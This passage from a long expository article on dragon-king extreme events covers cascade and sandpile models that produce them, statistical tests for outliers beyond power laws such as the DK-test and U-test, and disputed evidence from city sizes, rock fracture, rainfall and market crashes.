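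With a million nodes and ε at 0.00032, the inoculation version produced a power law with α of about 0.11 and an exponential fall-off at large sizes. The complex contagion version produced a similar curve, with α of about 0.24, plus a separate peak of events in which more than 99.9% of the nodes failed. These largest events fit both parts of Sornette's definition unusually well, because they depart from the distribution of the others and result from the failure of strong nodes, which plays little part in small events.

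Whether an event becomes system-wide depends mainly on how it starts. Weak nodes form clusters, with strong nodes between them, and when one weak node fails its whole cluster goes with it. For the failure to escape, some strong node must have two links to that cluster. A rough count shows how large the cluster has to be. A cluster of C nodes without loops has C + 2 links to the outside, so there are about C²/2 pairs of links. If the network has S strong nodes, two given links end at the same strong node with a probability of about 2/(3S). The expected number of strong nodes that fail is therefore about

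(C²/2) × 2/(3S) = C²/(3S),

and it reaches one when C is about √(3S). The arithmetic is that of the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough for two of them probably to share a birthday, because 23 people make 253 pairs.

A strong node that fails can bring down the next weak cluster, which puts more strong nodes at risk. One such step does not guarantee a system-wide failure, so the critical size is somewhat larger than the count implies. Lin and colleagues define it as the size at which the first cluster to fail has a 50% chance of causing a system-wide failure. In their simulations, it grew as N^0.59, where N is the number of nodes. In a network a hundred times larger, the critical cluster is only about 15 times larger, so a much smaller fraction of the network has to fail at the start. Large clusters are rare, however, and the theory for very small ε predicts that the overall probability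 of a dragon-king falls slowly with network size, as N^(−0.15). A network a thousand times larger would have slightly more than a third of the probability.

According to the theory, dragon-kings occur in the complex contagion version for every ε below 1, and Lin and colleagues confirmed this over several orders of magnitude. This result is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Sornette's diagram, in which mixing weak and strong parts should protect a system. Strong nodes contain most failures in this model, but they offer little protection once a failure is large enough to reach many of them from two sides.

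### Gradual and abrupt transitions

In a self-organizing system like the sandpile, driving adds load and dissipation removes it during cascades. Mikaberidze, Plaud and D'Souza (2023), in *Dragon kings in self-organized criticality systems*, explain when the balance between the two produces a power law and when it produces dragon-kings. The outcome depends largely on what happens at the critical load, above which a cascade can sustain itself.

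In a continuous transition, a load slightly above the critical value can sustain only slight activity. Small amounts of excess load drain away, and the system stays near the critical point, where cascades follow a power law. In an abrupt transition, the quiet state becomes unstable at a threshold load, and activity jumps to a high level. Activity stays high even after the load falls below that threshold, so one event removes a lot of load before the system becomes quiet again. Muñoz and his collaborators had already shown that this cycle produces small cascades that follow a power law, along with a peak of huge ones.

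More surprisingly, Mikaberidze and colleagues found that a continuous transition can also produce dragon-kings. A system can stay quiet above its critical load until a disturbance happens to set off a large cascade, and driving adds more load in the meantime. If each addition is big and dissipation is weak, the eventual cascade is enormous.

The condition takes only a few steps to derive, leaving out constant factors. Let each step of driving add ΔE to the average load, and let each toppling remove ε (here the dissipation, not the probability in Lin's model). Just above the critical load, the chance that a disturbance starts a large cascade is proportional to the excess load. After j steps without one, the excess is jΔE, so the chances so far add up to about j²ΔE/2. A large cascade becomes likely when j reaches roughly 1/√ΔE. By then the excess load is about √ΔE, and removing it takes

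√ΔE / ε

topplings, which is the typical size of a dragon-king.

The next step is to find the upper limit of an ordinary power law in the same system. Over time, the average cascade must remove as much load as each step adds, so its size is ΔE/ε. In the simplest approximation, which ignores the details of who is connected to whom, α is 1/2, and the average then grows as the square root of the upper limit. That limit is therefore about (ΔE/ε)². If the dragon-king size is much the smaller of the two, overshooting cascades remove the load before ordinary ones can reach their limit, and a separate peak forms. Setting √ΔE/ε far below (ΔE/ε)² and rearranging gives

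ΔE ≫ ε^(2/3).

If dissipation falls by a factor of a thousand, the driving steps must be a hundred times smaller to keep the system on the same side of the boundary. Mikaberidze and colleagues checked the formula on networks of 5,000 nodes, using a model of spreading infection and a sandpile that could receive several grains at once. The boundary had the predicted shape, but its position depended on a constant that they had to fit separately. On networks of the same type, the constant was 4 for the infection model and 0.013 for the sandpile. The formula therefore describes how the boundary moves but gives little idea of where it lies in a new system.

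This result shows that the sandpile, the standard example of a system without dragon-kings, can produce them under the same toppling rule if the driving is coarse enough. The contrast between Lin's two versions is also less clear, because both produced a separate group of large failures when Mikaberidze and colleagues held the share of weak nodes fixed above its critical value instead of letting it adjust. As that share rose, the size of these failures increased smoothly in the inoculation version and jumped in the complex contagion version.

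### Sandpiles on oscillators

*Sandpile cascades on oscillator networks* (Mikaberidze and D'Souza, 2022) combines the sandpile with a standard model of synchronization. Each node carries a load, as in the sandpile, and also has a phase, like the position of a hand on a clock. Between arrivals of new load, every node adjusts its phase towards those of its neighbours. Nodes that are out of step can hold less load. New load then lands on a random node and may set off a cascade. Afterwards, each toppled node restarts at a random phase, which is likely to put it out of step.

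Toppling disturbs the phases, which makes further toppling easier. Most of the time, the nodes are synchronized, cascades are small, and load builds up. At a tipping point, one large cascade knocks so many nodes out of sync that a larger one follows, and the whole system's load drains away. The nodes then synchronize again and the cycle restarts. Some cascades need no new load, because a node can also become overloaded by losing capacity.

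Synchronization produces the system-wide events in the row of blocks, but in this model it keeps the system calm, and the catastrophe comes when synchronization breaks down. The long calm also lets so much load accumulate. Power grids partly inspired the model, since generators must run in phase, but Mikaberidze and D'Souza say they did not aim to reproduce a grid faithfully. Cascades in the model are instantaneous and synchronization is slower, whereas generators in a real grid synchronize in about a second and cascading outages can take tens of minutes.

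### Runaway growth, condensation and crowding

A dragon-king can also come at the end of growth that keeps speeding itself up. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar under a constant pulling force F. As damage thins the bar, the same force acts on a smaller cross-section A, so the stress F/A rises and the damage accelerates:

dA/dt = −(F/A)^n, with n positive.

The solution is

A(t) = A₀ · (1 − t/t_c)^(1/(n+1)),

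where A₀ is the initial cross-section and t_c = A₀^(n+1) / [(n+1)F^n]. The cross-section reaches zero, and the stress becomes infinite, at the finite time t_c. With n = 3, the stress takes about 94% of the bar's life to double. The second doubling takes about 6%, and the third less than half a percent. Exponential growth, by contrast, has a constant doubling time and never becomes infinite at a finite time. Nothing real becomes infinite either. The bar snaps shortly before t_c, in a final break like that of a composite material. Sornette's theory of market bubbles relies on the same kind of acceleration, and so do his attempts to forecast crashes.

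Dragon-kings can also form through condensation, which doesn't require an accident or a sudden release. Yukalov and Sornette modelled how a population divides itself among cities when larger cities are more attractive. Below a critical strength of attraction, city sizes follow the usual power law. Above it, a finite fraction of the whole population gathers in the largest city, much as the particles of a very cold gas collect in their lowest energy state. This could explain why Paris is so much larger than other French cities. If the attraction is stronger still, the second city can separate from the rest, and then the third. Citations can behave similarly. If papers attract new citations in proportion to the number they already have, the result is a power law, but if the attraction grows faster than that, a few papers end up with a finite share of all citations.

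In crowding, people imitate one another without intending to. Johnson and Tivnan simulated traders who choose among a limited set of strategies and do best when they are in the minority. With more traders than strategies, many inevitably hold the same one. When that strategy has been successful, they all use it and buy or sell at the same time, which moves the price sharply. The movement soon ends because a strategy that most traders follow can't put them in the minority. According to Sornette and Ouillon, the price is more predictable during these episodes than at other times.

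### From a model to a real system

Most of these models contain a feedback that small events barely trigger. A slipping block loads its neighbours, a failed cluster exposes strong nodes to failure from two sides, and toppling puts oscillators out of step. Once an event is large enough, or enough load has built up, the feedback carries it through the system until there is little left to fail or release. The size of the largest events then depends mainly on the system's size and stored load, not on α. Li and colleagues also list outside shocks as a mechanism, such as the meteorite that struck 66 million years ago. This fits poorly with Sornette's focus on events that a system produces itself.

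A model that can produce dragon-kings does not show that a given real system produces them. Depending on the stiffness, the friction and the number of blocks, the row of blocks can yield a clean power law, a peak at half the row's length or slips of the whole row, and a modeller who wants a peak can usually find settings that give one. A peak in real data would not identify the mechanism either. Mikaberidze and colleagues mention other possible causes, such as load arriving so fast that separate cascades overlap. Sornette's diagram has no units for coupling or heterogeneity, and placing a real system on it would require measuring both without using the system's event sizes.

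The seizure experiment partly answers this objection, because the researchers made a prediction from the diagram and then altered the brain to test it. The network models are supported only by simulations. For earthquakes, Li and colleagues cite the sliding blocks as one reason to expect dragon-kings, but they acknowledge that forecasts based on characteristic earthquakes have repeatedly failed. Six earthquakes of about magnitude 6 near Parkfield in California had seemed regular enough to forecast the next one, but it came in 2004, more than ten years after the forecast's 95% confidence interval had ended.

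## Statistical tests for dragon-kings

A list of event sizes is enough to calculate how improbable the largest ones are under a power law. The calculation is easy when α is known, because α alone fixes the probability of any gap between the two largest events. But researchers usually have to estimate α from the same list, which may hold only a few dozen events. A single huge event lowers the estimate, and a lower α makes that event less improbable. Pisarenko and Sornette (2011), in *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions*, proposed two tests that handle this problem differently.

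### The DK-test

Under the null model, every event above a cutoff h comes from one power law. Let x = ln(X/h) be the logarithm of an event's size relative to the cutoff. Then

P(x > s) = P(X > h·e^s) = e^(−αs),

so the logarithms follow an exponential distribution with rate α. Sort them from largest to smallest as x(1), x(2), …, x(n). The spacing below the event of rank k is x(k) − x(k+1), and for the smallest event it is simply x(n), its distance from the cutoff.

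Light bulbs help to explain how these spacings behave. Suppose n bulbs start burning together and their lifetimes are exponential with failure rate α. Such bulbs do not age, so one that has burned for a year is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one. While k bulbs are still burning, their combined failure rate is kα, whatever happened earlier, and the average wait for the next failure is 1/(kα). That wait is the spacing x(k) − x(k+1), since x(1) is the longest lifetime and x(n) the shortest. Multiplying each spacing by its rank,

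z(k) = k · [x(k) − x(k+1)],

therefore gives n independent exponential variables that all have the same mean, 1/α.

Let r be the number of suspected dragon-kings. The test statistic compares the top r values with the others:

T = mean of z(1), …, z(r) ÷ mean of z(r+1), …, z(n).

A different α would multiply every z by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio, so the test doesn't require knowing α. Each 2αz(k) has a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, and a sum of r such independent quantities has a chi-squared distribution with 2r. T is thus the ratio of two independent chi-squared variables, each divided by its degrees of freedom, so it exactly follows an F distribution with (2r, 2(n−r)) degrees of freedom. The p-value is the probability that a variable with this distribution exceeds the observed T.

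A tiny example shows the steps. Four events have sizes of 100, 8, 3 and 1.5, and the cutoff is 1.

| Rank k | Size | Logarithm x(k) | Spacing | z(k) = k × spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.61 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.08 | 0.98 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.10 | 0.69 | 2.08 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1.62 |

With r = 1, T is 2.53 divided by the mean of the other three values, 1.89, which gives 1.34. The p-value for r = 1 has a simple formula. If the other n − 1 values have mean M, then z(1) exceeds T·M with probability e^(−αTM), and averaging over all the values that M could take gives

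p = (1 + T/(n−1))^(−(n−1)).

The largest of the four events is more than twelve times the size of the second largest, but a power law would produce a T at least this high in a third of such samples (p = 0.33).

With 11 events and T = 4, p is 1.4^(−10), or about 0.035. If α were known exactly, p for the same gap would be e^(−4), or 0.018, so estimating α from ten spacings roughly doubles the p-value. A T well below 1 suggests instead that the tail bends down below the power law.

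Pisarenko and Sornette advise using only the 20 to 30 largest events. The spacings between small events are tiny, and multiplying them by a high rank magnifies any error in them.

### Searching many datasets

A p-value of 0.035 is moderately good evidence if the researcher tested only one dataset. Suppose instead that someone tests ten unrelated datasets of 11 events each, and that all ten follow power laws. The chance that at least one gives a T of 4 or more is

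1 − (1 − 0.035)^10,

or about 30%. The simplest remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of datasets. With 11 events, a single test at the 5% level requires a T of about 3.5, and one of ten such tests requires about 7. Because T compares logarithms, that is a much bigger step than it looks. If the other ten events suggest an α of 1, the largest must be about 1,100 times the second largest, instead of 33 times.

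Counting the searches is the hard part. A researcher who looks through ten records and tests only the one with a lone point at the end of its graph has in effect tested all ten. Trying several cutoffs, values of r or measures of size also adds chances of a false alarm, but these trials overlap, so dividing the significance threshold by their number would overcorrect. Li and colleagues accept a warning from the seismologists Main and Naylor that searching for dragon-kings can itself introduce a hidden bias, which a test of a large gap has to take into account.

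### The U-test and the sizes of cities

In the DK-test, the size of the largest event matters only through its distance from the second largest. The U-test uses the size itself. Pisarenko and Sornette first estimate α from the events that are not under suspicion. The suspects enter this estimate only as r events larger than the rest, so their exact sizes cannot distort it. They then calculate, for each rank, how likely the fitted law is to produce an event of that rank at least as large as the observed one. For the largest of n events this probability is

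p = 1 − [1 − (h/X)^α]^n.

Pisarenko and Sornette applied both tests to city populations. For Great Britain, they used the 194 cities with at least 50,300 inhabitants and estimated α at 1.502 with London excluded. London had 7.62 million inhabitants, 151 times the cutoff. Under the fitted law, the probability that a given city is that large is about 0.0005, and the probability that at least one of 194 cities is that large is 0.098. This is just under their threshold of 0.10, so London qualified as a dragon-king.

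The U-test treats the estimated exponent α as exact. The British estimate has a standard error of about 0.11, and changing α by that much shifts London's p-value to 0.06 or 0.16, depending on the direction. Whether the test identifies London as a dragon-king therefore depends on the second digit of α. The DK-test gave p-values above 0.10 when Pisarenko and Sornette compared the spacing below London with the next two to four spacings, and below 0.10 when they used five or more.

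The other results are just as uneven. In the table, "agglomeration" means a city together with its continuous suburbs.

| Population data | Number above the cutoff | Lowest U-test p-value in the top ten | DK-test below 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British cities | 194 | 0.098 (London) | Yes, with five or more comparison spacings |
| British agglomerations | 116 | 0.52 | No |
| Russian cities | 63 | 0.21 | Yes, for Moscow and St Petersburg together |
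| French cities | 39 | 0.12 (Paris) | No |
| French agglomerations | 37 | 0.14 (Paris) | Yes, with p as low as 0.007 |
| German cities, lower cutoff | 55 | 0.43 | No |
| German cities, higher cutoff | 15 | 0.0006 | Yes, for the four largest |
| US cities | 283 | 0.40 | No |
| US agglomerations, lower cutoff | 39 | 0.27 | No |
| US agglomerations, higher cutoff | 14 | 0.099 (Los Angeles) | Yes, for the three largest, with six to eight comparison spacings |

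Whether London and Paris are dragon-kings depends on the administrative boundary used, since London stands out only as a city and Paris only as an agglomeration. Moscow and St Petersburg pass one test and fail the other. On logarithmic axes, the curve of Russian cities bends down below these two, so a straight line describes it poorly. Pisarenko and Sornette say that a lognormal distribution might be more appropriate, but that the DK-test would then not apply.

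Their abstract cites Germany as a country without dragon-kings, but this is true only for the lower cutoff. When they fitted the power law to the cities ranked 5 to 15 instead, α rose from 1.3 to 4.5, and the four largest cities lay far above the new, steeper line. In the United States, a higher cutoff also made New York, Los Angeles and Chicago marginal candidates. Pisarenko and Sornette suggest that it may be worthwhile to define a dragon-king relative to some number of the events just below it. This definition acknowledges that the result depends on the cutoff, but it gives up the idea that an event is or is not a dragon-king regardless of which events it is compared with.

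They also chose the cutoff and the number of suspected outliers by looking at the graph, and the p-values do not allow for testing what already looked unusual. The threshold of 0.10 is also lenient. Even if cities in all 13 countries tested followed power laws, each test would be expected to flag one or two countries. Two results, for the German cities with the higher cutoff and the French agglomerations, have p-values low enough to remain notable after allowing for much of this. The German result disappears with the lower cutoff, so it depends on a choice made by eye. Paris was already the first example in 1998, which gives independent reason to think it unusual but also means the French result is not a new discovery.

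### Outliers that hide one another

If the two largest events in a record are the same size, the spacing between them is zero, so the DK-test with r = 1 gives T = 0 and a p-value of 1, however far both lie from the rest. Statisticians call this masking. The opposite error, swamping, occurs when a genuine outlier makes ordinary events look abnormal. For example, in a test of 11 events with r = 3, z(1) might be 12, z(2) and z(3) both 1, and the average of the other eight values 1. Then T is 14/3 and p is below 0.01, so the test rejects the null model for a block of three events, although only the first is unusual.

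Wheatley and Sornette (2015), in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, compared ways of avoiding both masking and swamping. The DK-test was weaker than most of its rivals even when there was only one outlier, and in a later review Li and colleagues rate it as severely prone to both errors.

Researchers who do not know how many outliers to expect can test one event at a time. In inward testing, they start with the largest event. If the test rejects the null model, they remove that event and test the next largest, stopping at the first event that passes. In outward testing, they choose a maximum number of outliers, say ten, set aside the nine largest events and test the tenth. If it is abnormal, they count all ten as outliers. If not, they put the ninth largest back, test it, and continue towards the largest in the same way.

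Statisticians had come to prefer outward testing because it suffers less from masking. However, it involves up to ten tests, each of which could falsely reject the null model. For a sample of 50, Wheatley and Sornette calculated that each test must use a level of about 1.8% to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 10%. Inward testing needs no such correction because a false alarm can occur only if the first test rejects the null model.

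They therefore tried to cure inward testing of masking. A common statistic divides the event under test by the sum of that event and all smaller ones. When several outliers are present, the unremoved ones inflate the sum and hide the event under test. Wheatley and Sornette leave the m largest events out of the sum altogether:

x(j) / [x(m+1) + x(m+2) + … + x(n)],

where m is the greatest number of outliers that anyone expects. They call this the max-robust-sum statistic. As in the DK-test, α cancels. They found the distribution of the ratio under the null model by simulating 50,000 samples.

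Another method fits a mixture of two populations. It assumes that the logarithms of ordinary event sizes follow an exponential distribution, and that those of dragon-kings follow a bell curve with its own centre and width. A likelihood ratio test compares this mixture with a single exponential. The fit also gives each event a probability of being a dragon-king, so there is no need to test events in sequence.

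To compare the methods, Wheatley and Sornette simulated 5,000 samples of 50 events for each of four situations. The logarithms of the ordinary events had a mean of 1, and they set every test to a target false-alarm rate of 10%. The table shows the share of samples in which each method rejected the null model.

| What the sample contains | Inward (max-robust-sum) | Outward (max-sum) | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
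| No outliers | 10% | 11% | 14% |
| One outlier, at about 7 | 64% | 30% | 9% |
| Five outliers close together, at about 5 | 4% | 91% | 95% |
| Five outliers spread out above the rest | 95% | 96% | 63% |

No method is best in every case. Inward testing works well for a lone outlier but fails completely for a cluster, because it tests one event at a time. The largest of 50 ordinary events lies beyond 5.1 about a quarter of the time, so a largest event near 5 is not unusual. The chance of five ordinary events in that region is less than one in 10,000, but inward testing does not assess them together. The mixture method handles clusters well but hardly ever finds a single outlier, because it is based on the assumption that outliers form a cluster. It also gives somewhat too many false alarms. When outward testing raised a false alarm, it typically labelled six events as outliers, compared with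 one for inward testing.

Running every test and reporting only the most favourable result creates the multiple-testing problem again, so the choice of test should depend on what the proposed mechanism predicts. A mechanism that spreads failure through a whole system of fixed size, as in some block and network models, should produce a cluster of events of similar size, while runaway growth that stops at different points should produce events of more varied sizes.

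Wheatley and Sornette also retested city sizes in 14 countries with a statistic based on the size of the suspected outliers. London was the most significant case, and the result held for every sample from the 6 to the 35 largest British cities. For Paris as an agglomeration, p ranged from 0.02 to 0.15 as they varied the number of cities, and for the city proper it stayed between 0.1 and 0.2. For Moscow and St Petersburg, p averaged 0.09. For Jakarta, p fell below 0.10 only in samples of ten cities or fewer. The London result is much firmer than the earlier one, but they did not repeat the test for London as an agglomeration, where the earlier tests had found nothing.

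### When the null model is wrong

All of these p-values assume that the ordinary events follow the null model. Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, measured what happens when they do not. Their own test works with any distribution. If the null model gives a probability S of exceeding a certain size, the fraction of n events that actually exceed it should fall within about

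S ± 1.96 · √(S(1 − S)/n)

in 95% of samples. For example, if a record holds 1,000 events and the null model predicts that four of them exceed some size, the interval runs from roughly zero to eight. Nine events beyond that size would count as a significant departure. Janczura and Weron fit the null model to the events between the top 10% and the top 1%, leave out the top 1% so that possible dragon-kings cannot influence the fit, and check whether the largest events stay inside the interval.

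The interval applies to one size at a time, so scanning the whole tail will turn up departures more often than the stated level suggests. It also relies on a normal approximation that breaks down for the largest event, where the model predicts one event and the interval runs from about minus one to three. In their simulations, Janczura and Weron checked the fourth-largest event and got similar results for the eighth and twelfth, but they did not test the case of a single outsized event.

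Janczura and Weron then drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 events from a Pareto distribution with α = 1 and no dragon-kings. With a power law as the null model, the test flagged 1.7% of the samples at the 95% level, below the expected 5%. With a stretched exponential as the null model, it flagged 52.4%. Both models can match the data between the top 10% and the top 1%, but beyond that range the stretched exponential falls faster, so ordinary Pareto events appear too large. When they fitted the stretched exponential to a wider range, from the top 25% to the top 2.5%, the test flagged 96.6% of the samples. A wrong null model can therefore make the test report dragon-kings in most samples that contain none.

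When the reverse mistake was made, and data from a stretched exponential were tested against a power law, the test flagged 6.1% of samples of 1,000 and 96.5% of samples of 5,000. These departures were in the opposite direction, because the largest events were too small for a power law. More data do not help when the model is wrong, since a larger sample makes the misfit more significant, and a careless reader may mistake that for stronger evidence of special events. Janczura and Weron got opposite answers for the same stock market falls under two different fits, and concluded that dragon-kings are "a model dependent feature".

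Checking the null model before testing for outliers is a weak safeguard when samples are small. Wheatley and Sornette drew samples of 30 without outliers from a distribution with a slightly heavier tail than the exponential null model, then tested for three outliers at the 10% level. The tests gave false alarms in 30% to 50% of samples, depending on the statistic. A test that specified the correct alternative distribution missed the misfit half the time. The more general Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest distance between the data and the model, did worse. A finding that 30 events are "consistent with a power law" therefore gives little protection against false alarms.

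Errors in the other direction hide dragon-kings. If the curve of ordinary events bends down, a straight line fitted to the whole curve is too shallow, and even a very large event can fall below the line. This explains why Jakarta stood out only in the smallest samples.

Wheatley and Sornette respond by raising the cutoff to test only events further into the tail. Most heavy-tailed distributions look increasingly like a power law there, by the theorem on exceedances over a high threshold, so the null model becomes safer, but fewer events remain. They suggest repeating the test as the cutoff rises and trusting only a run of consecutive rejections. For samples of 10 to 100 events, they give a rough rule, based on simulations rather than a proof, that the run should be about a tenth as long as the sample. With 50 events, the test should therefore reject at five successive cutoffs.

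A small sample from the tail is often not enough to tell a power law from another distribution. *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact* (2026) uses tests based on the fact that, above any cutoff in a true power law, the logarithms x have a standard deviation equal to their mean. When the data came from a power law, the tests rejected it at the intended rate of 5%. When the data came from a lognormal distribution, the 100 largest points still passed as a power law in 90% of runs, and even the 500 largest passed in half. Pisarenko and Sornette's test uses 20 to 30 points. Mistaking a lognormal for a power law would hide dragon-kings more often than create false ones, because a lognormal tail bends down. But a sample too small to detect a lighter tail is also unlikely to detect a slightly heavier one, and heavier tails cause false alarms.

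### Replacing judgement with rules

Much of the criticism so far concerns choices researchers made by eye. Li and Sornette (2025), in *Haicheng and Tangshan Earthquakes as Potential Dragon-Kings*, replaced most of these choices with explicit rules. They first map the density of past earthquakes and treat each dense patch as a separate population, so nobody has to draw a boundary around a fault. Within each patch, the lower cutoff is the smallest magnitude above which a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does not reject the usual power law. They then do a second fit, giving extra weight to the tail, to find the magnitude at which the largest earthquakes begin to depart from the power law. Every earthquake above that magnitude becomes a candidate dragon-king.

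Li and Sornette then test the candidates inwards with the max-robust-sum statistic. They compare each result with 10,000 simulated catalogues that follow the power law, and repeat the analysis for many definitions of a dense patch. Finally, they remove the earthquakes that failed the test, estimate the power law again and retest. This improves on choosing a cutoff by eye because fixed rules determine both cutoffs and other researchers can apply the same code to other regions.

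As Li and Sornette describe them, the simulations reproduce the fitted power law but not the search for the point where the data depart from it. Even a random catalogue has a point where it departs most from a straight line, so leaving out the search would make the real catalogue look more unusual than it is. Running the complete procedure on every simulated catalogue would fix this with little extra work.

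Rules still leave the analyst some choices. Li and Sornette had to decide whether to compare a large earthquake with those before it, those after it or both, and how to express its magnitude. On the local magnitude scale, all 18 of their main p-values were below 0.10, but 11 rose above 0.10 when they used the smaller moment magnitudes for the two main earthquakes. They defend the local scale because the catalogue uses it for the smaller earthquakes, which is reasonable. They also conclude that whether an event is a dragon-king depends on the period and the reference population, so it is not simply an intrinsic yes-or-no property of the event.

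### A fair test

These results suggest a procedure that would meet most of the objections:

1. Before looking at the largest events, define the population, the measure of size and the number of possible dragon-kings. If the data are already familiar, use them to form the hypothesis and test it on other data.
2. Fit the null model without the suspected events. Try at least one alternative, such as a lognormal or a tapered power law, and see whether the verdict changes.
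3. Choose the test from the mechanism. Inward testing suits a lone or scattered dragon-king, and a mixture suits a cluster of similar sizes.
4. Repeat the test over a range of cutoffs and look for a run of rejections.
5. Simulate the entire procedure under the null model, including any automatic choice of cutoff, and take the p-value from those simulations.
6. Report every dataset, measure and test, and adjust the significance level for their number.

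If the null model still fails, the large events are improbable under a set of assumptions that includes a common distribution, accurate measurements, stable conditions and independent events. Any of these assumptions could be false. City populations, for example, are not independent, since people who move to the capital leave other cities. Earthquakes trigger aftershocks, and sizes recorded over a century may come from a system that has changed. Li and Sornette caution that a statistical anomaly is not definitive proof of a distinct mechanism.

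A p-value is also not the probability that an event is ordinary. Suppose one in ten of the records researchers examine contains a lone dragon-king like the one in Wheatley and Sornette's simulations. In 100 records of 50 events each, inward testing at the 10% level would detect about 6 of the 10 real dragon-kings and raise 9 false alarms among the other 90 records. Only about two in five reported dragon-kings would be real. Researchers can raise that share by testing records where independent evidence for the mechanism already makes a dragon-king more likely.

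Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not prove that a system is safe. In this example, the test misses about 4 of the 10 dragon-kings in the data, and no test on event sizes can detect one that has yet to occur.

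## The evidence from nature, laboratories and markets

Laboratory experiments provide the clearest evidence for dragon-kings because researchers can break many samples and record the cracks inside each. A stock market or a stretch of the Earth's crust has only one history, and researchers usually disagree about its largest events because they describe the smaller ones differently.

### Rocks and composites

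In the composite samples that Sornette describes, the smaller cracks followed much the same power law throughout a sample's life, and only the final break departed from it. Lei found the same pattern in rock. Sornette and Ouillon report that in his experiments the break of the whole sample was far larger than a power law fitted to the smaller cracks would predict, whether those cracks came before or after the break. Main and Naylor report such an event in nearly all laboratory tests on rock.

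This regularity is stronger evidence than the size of any one break. Suppose the final break releases a thousand times more energy than the largest crack before it. A power law with α = 2/3, the value for earthquakes, would produce a difference that large in 1% of samples, so the chance of seeing it in ten samples in a row is one in 10^20. The factor of a thousand is only illustrative. Sornette's graph marks the final break with an arrow, not a measured point, and he cites the audible snap as a sign of its energy. Sornette and Ouillon describe the difference as "orders of magnitude".

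Lei identified two ways the break can happen. In the first, cracking accelerates until many small cracks join up across the sample. In the second, the rock has flaws on several scales, and a crack that outgrows one scale moves on to the next, becoming hard to stop beyond a certain size. The outcome also depends on the material. In Amitrano's computer model, low internal friction makes a sample deform gradually, while higher friction makes it brittle and produces unusually large ruptures. At a friction of 0.5, a realistic value for the Earth's crust, a power law fits every rupture except the final one.

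A sceptic could object that the final break is not an outlier among the cracks because it belongs to a different population. A sample can crack thousands of times but can break in two only once, and it does so because the experimenter keeps loading it. The same objection applies to another of Sornette and Ouillon's candidates, the fall of a stick balanced on a fingertip.

The objection is partly right. The experimenter ensures that each sample ends in one final break, so these experiments can't show how often dragon-kings occur in a system that survives them. But the final break grows out of the earlier cracks and releases the same kind of energy. An engineer who used the power law of those cracks to estimate the largest possible release would be badly wrong, which is the error Sornette warns about. Material failure therefore shows that dragon-kings exist, at least in systems that one event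 can destroy. Markets and faults survive their crashes and earthquakes, so the evidence for dragon-kings there has to come from their own records.

### A storm and some avalanches

In December 1999, a storm in Venezuela brought 410.4 mm of rain in one day, when the previous record was 140 mm. It followed two unusually wet weeks. Standard models could not account for the storm, and Süveges and Davison's mixture model assigned it to the heavy-tailed class of long wet spells. Sornette and Ouillon attribute the model's single-day classes to local convection.

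Chance is still a serious alternative explanation. The new record was 2.9 times the old one. If the tail of daily rainfall followed a power law with α = 3, the largest storm would be at least 2.9 times the second largest 4% of the time, or 12% of the time with α = 2. Researchers also chose to study this airport because the storm hit it, and among 25 unrelated weather stations with α = 3, about one should have a ratio this large.

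The mixture model doesn't establish that the storm was a dragon-king, because Süveges and Davison fitted it to data that included the storm. The heavy tail of the long wet spells therefore depends partly on the event it is meant to explain. Wind and sea-temperature records might identify such spells independently of the rainfall. For now, the storm is good evidence that the standard models were wrong, but only suggestive evidence of a dragon-king.

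Snow avalanches present the opposite problem because their mechanisms are visible but data are scarce. In a review that Sornette and Ouillon summarise, Ancey describes avalanches that filled hollows, flattened forest or switched to a new path, and so ran far beyond the zones planners had mapped. Each process removes an obstacle that would stop a smaller avalanche. But a single path has too few avalanches for a statistical test, and pooling data from a whole mountain range could produce a clean power law that hides the special cases. Ancey also acknowledges that poor maps or an incomplete understanding of the physics may explain some of the surprises.

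### The dispute over market crashes

Sornette argues for studying drawdowns using the example of a three-day crash in which the market falls 10% each day. The Nasdaq index falls 10% in a day about once every four years, or on one trading day in a thousand. If successive days were independent, three such falls in a row would have a probability of one in a billion and happen about once in 4 million years. Yet markets around the world have had many crashes of this size in recent decades. Large losses must therefore cluster, which a list of daily returns obscures by recording each crash as several separate losses.

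The argument proves that losses are not independent, but ordinary turbulence could explain the dependence. If a 10% fall raises the chance of another the next day to one in ten, three in a row would happen about once every 400 years, or every 36 years if the chance rises to one in three. Moderate losses may cluster in the same way, in which case crashes could lie on the same curve as all other drawdowns.

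Johansen and Sornette found that about 99% of drawdowns fit a stretched exponential that falls only slightly more slowly than an ordinary exponential. At the 99.9% confidence level, they rejected the hypothesis that the rest came from the same distribution. They reported similar outliers in currencies, bonds, commodities and the shares of large American companies. Li and colleagues reported that extreme drawdowns were 10 to 100 times more frequent than the fitted curve predicts.

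Janczura and Weron repeated the Nasdaq analysis with 7,661 daily closing values from February 1971 to May 2000. They counted 1,543 drawdowns, slightly more than the original 1,495, perhaps because their prices had a different precision. Their results, and those of a later study of price movements within the day, depend heavily on the null model:

| Analysis | Data | Null model | Drawdowns that stand out |
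|---|---|---|---|
| Johansen and Sornette | 1,495 Nasdaq drawdowns | Stretched exponential fitted to all | About 1% |
| Janczura and Weron, first fit | 1,543 Nasdaq drawdowns | Stretched exponential fitted to all | Nearly all of the largest 10% |
| Janczura and Weron, second fit | The same 1,543 | Stretched exponential fitted between the top 10% and top 1% | None |
| Wheatley and Sornette | Drawdowns within the day in 11 futures contracts | Power law fitted to the tail | At least one in 8 of the 11 contracts |

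Janczura and Weron conclude from the contrast between the two fits that dragon-kings depend on the model. They think the first fit fails because drawdowns need a heavier-tailed distribution, not because crashes are special.

Sornette and Ouillon replied that the second fit could not have found the outliers. If the largest 10% of drawdowns are a separate and uniform population, a curve fitted inside that population will describe its largest members too. They took the first fit as proof that the smaller 90% of drawdowns follow one distribution and the largest 10% follow another with a heavier tail. They argue that different mechanisms must produce the second group and that its members are the dragon-kings.

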